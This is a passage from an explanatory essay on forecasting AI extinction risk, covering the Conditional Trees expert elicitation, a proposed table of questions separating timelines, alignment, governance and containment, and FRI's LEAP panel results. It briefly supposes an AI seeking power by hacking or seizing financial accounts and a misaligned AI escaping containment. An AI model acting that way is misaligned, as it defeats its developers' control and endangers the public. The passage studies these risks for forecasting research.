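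Forecasters can guard against after-the-fact explanations by saying in advance what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would strongly affect their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI worth more than $5 million because it has sought power, for example by hacking or taking over financial accounts. For each question, a group of eight forecasters estimated how likely the event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

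If the event happens and a forecaster's estimate doesn't change, their stated reasoning probably wasn't the basis for it. The method also gives some idea of which factors matter to which forecasters. Experts tended to find questions about alignment more informative than superforecasters did, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. The most informative question for the eight forecasters was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectually. They treated it as about 6% as informative as being told whether AI would cause extinction. That question covers both alignment and governance, so a "yes" would raise their estimates without showing which had mattered more.

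### Questions that would show the source of a change

To separate the causes, a researcher would need to specify both the arrival date and the level of safety effort when asking about alignment. The following questions would largely separate them.

| Question | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| If governments don't slow it down, when will AI surpass the best humans at nearly all mental work? | Different timelines |
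| If it arrives in 2030, 2040 or 2060 and companies make today's level of effort, how likely is it to seek power against their wishes? | A different view of alignment difficulty |
| For each of those years, how much effort will companies make, and how likely are governments to delay the AI? | A different view of governance before it arrives |
| If it arrives misaligned in each of those years, how likely are people to contain it? | A different view of how well institutions and defences would cope |
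| How likely is a catastrophe from AI that does what its users want? | More or less worry about misuse, war or dictatorship |
| What is your overall probability, before and after allowing for other people's views? | A different method or more deference to others |

The same people would have to answer identically worded questions at least twice, and give their overall probability before seeing what their other answers implied. If their overall probability rose while their answers for 2030, 2040 and 2060 stayed the same, shorter timelines would be the likely cause. If it rose and none of the other answers changed, they had probably changed their method or become more worried. The order problem would remain, since a forecaster could change several answers at once, but readers could see which ones had changed.

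No published elicitation from 2025 or 2026 seems to use the whole set. Greenblatt and Alexander vary the level of safety effort, but each gives one person's view at a single point in time. Field asked respondents to rate the nine statements before and after a short reading, but recorded levels of agreement instead of probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel comes closest because it can ask the same people again. *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. In the spring of 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute reported that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These average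 increases were small, but 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

The scale measures the size of AI's effect, whether good or bad, so a respondent who gives a higher answer could be expecting either a cure for cancer or a takeover. The panel's catastrophe question distinguishes slow from rapid progress, but it doesn't separate how likely the AI is to be misaligned from how well institutions would contain it.
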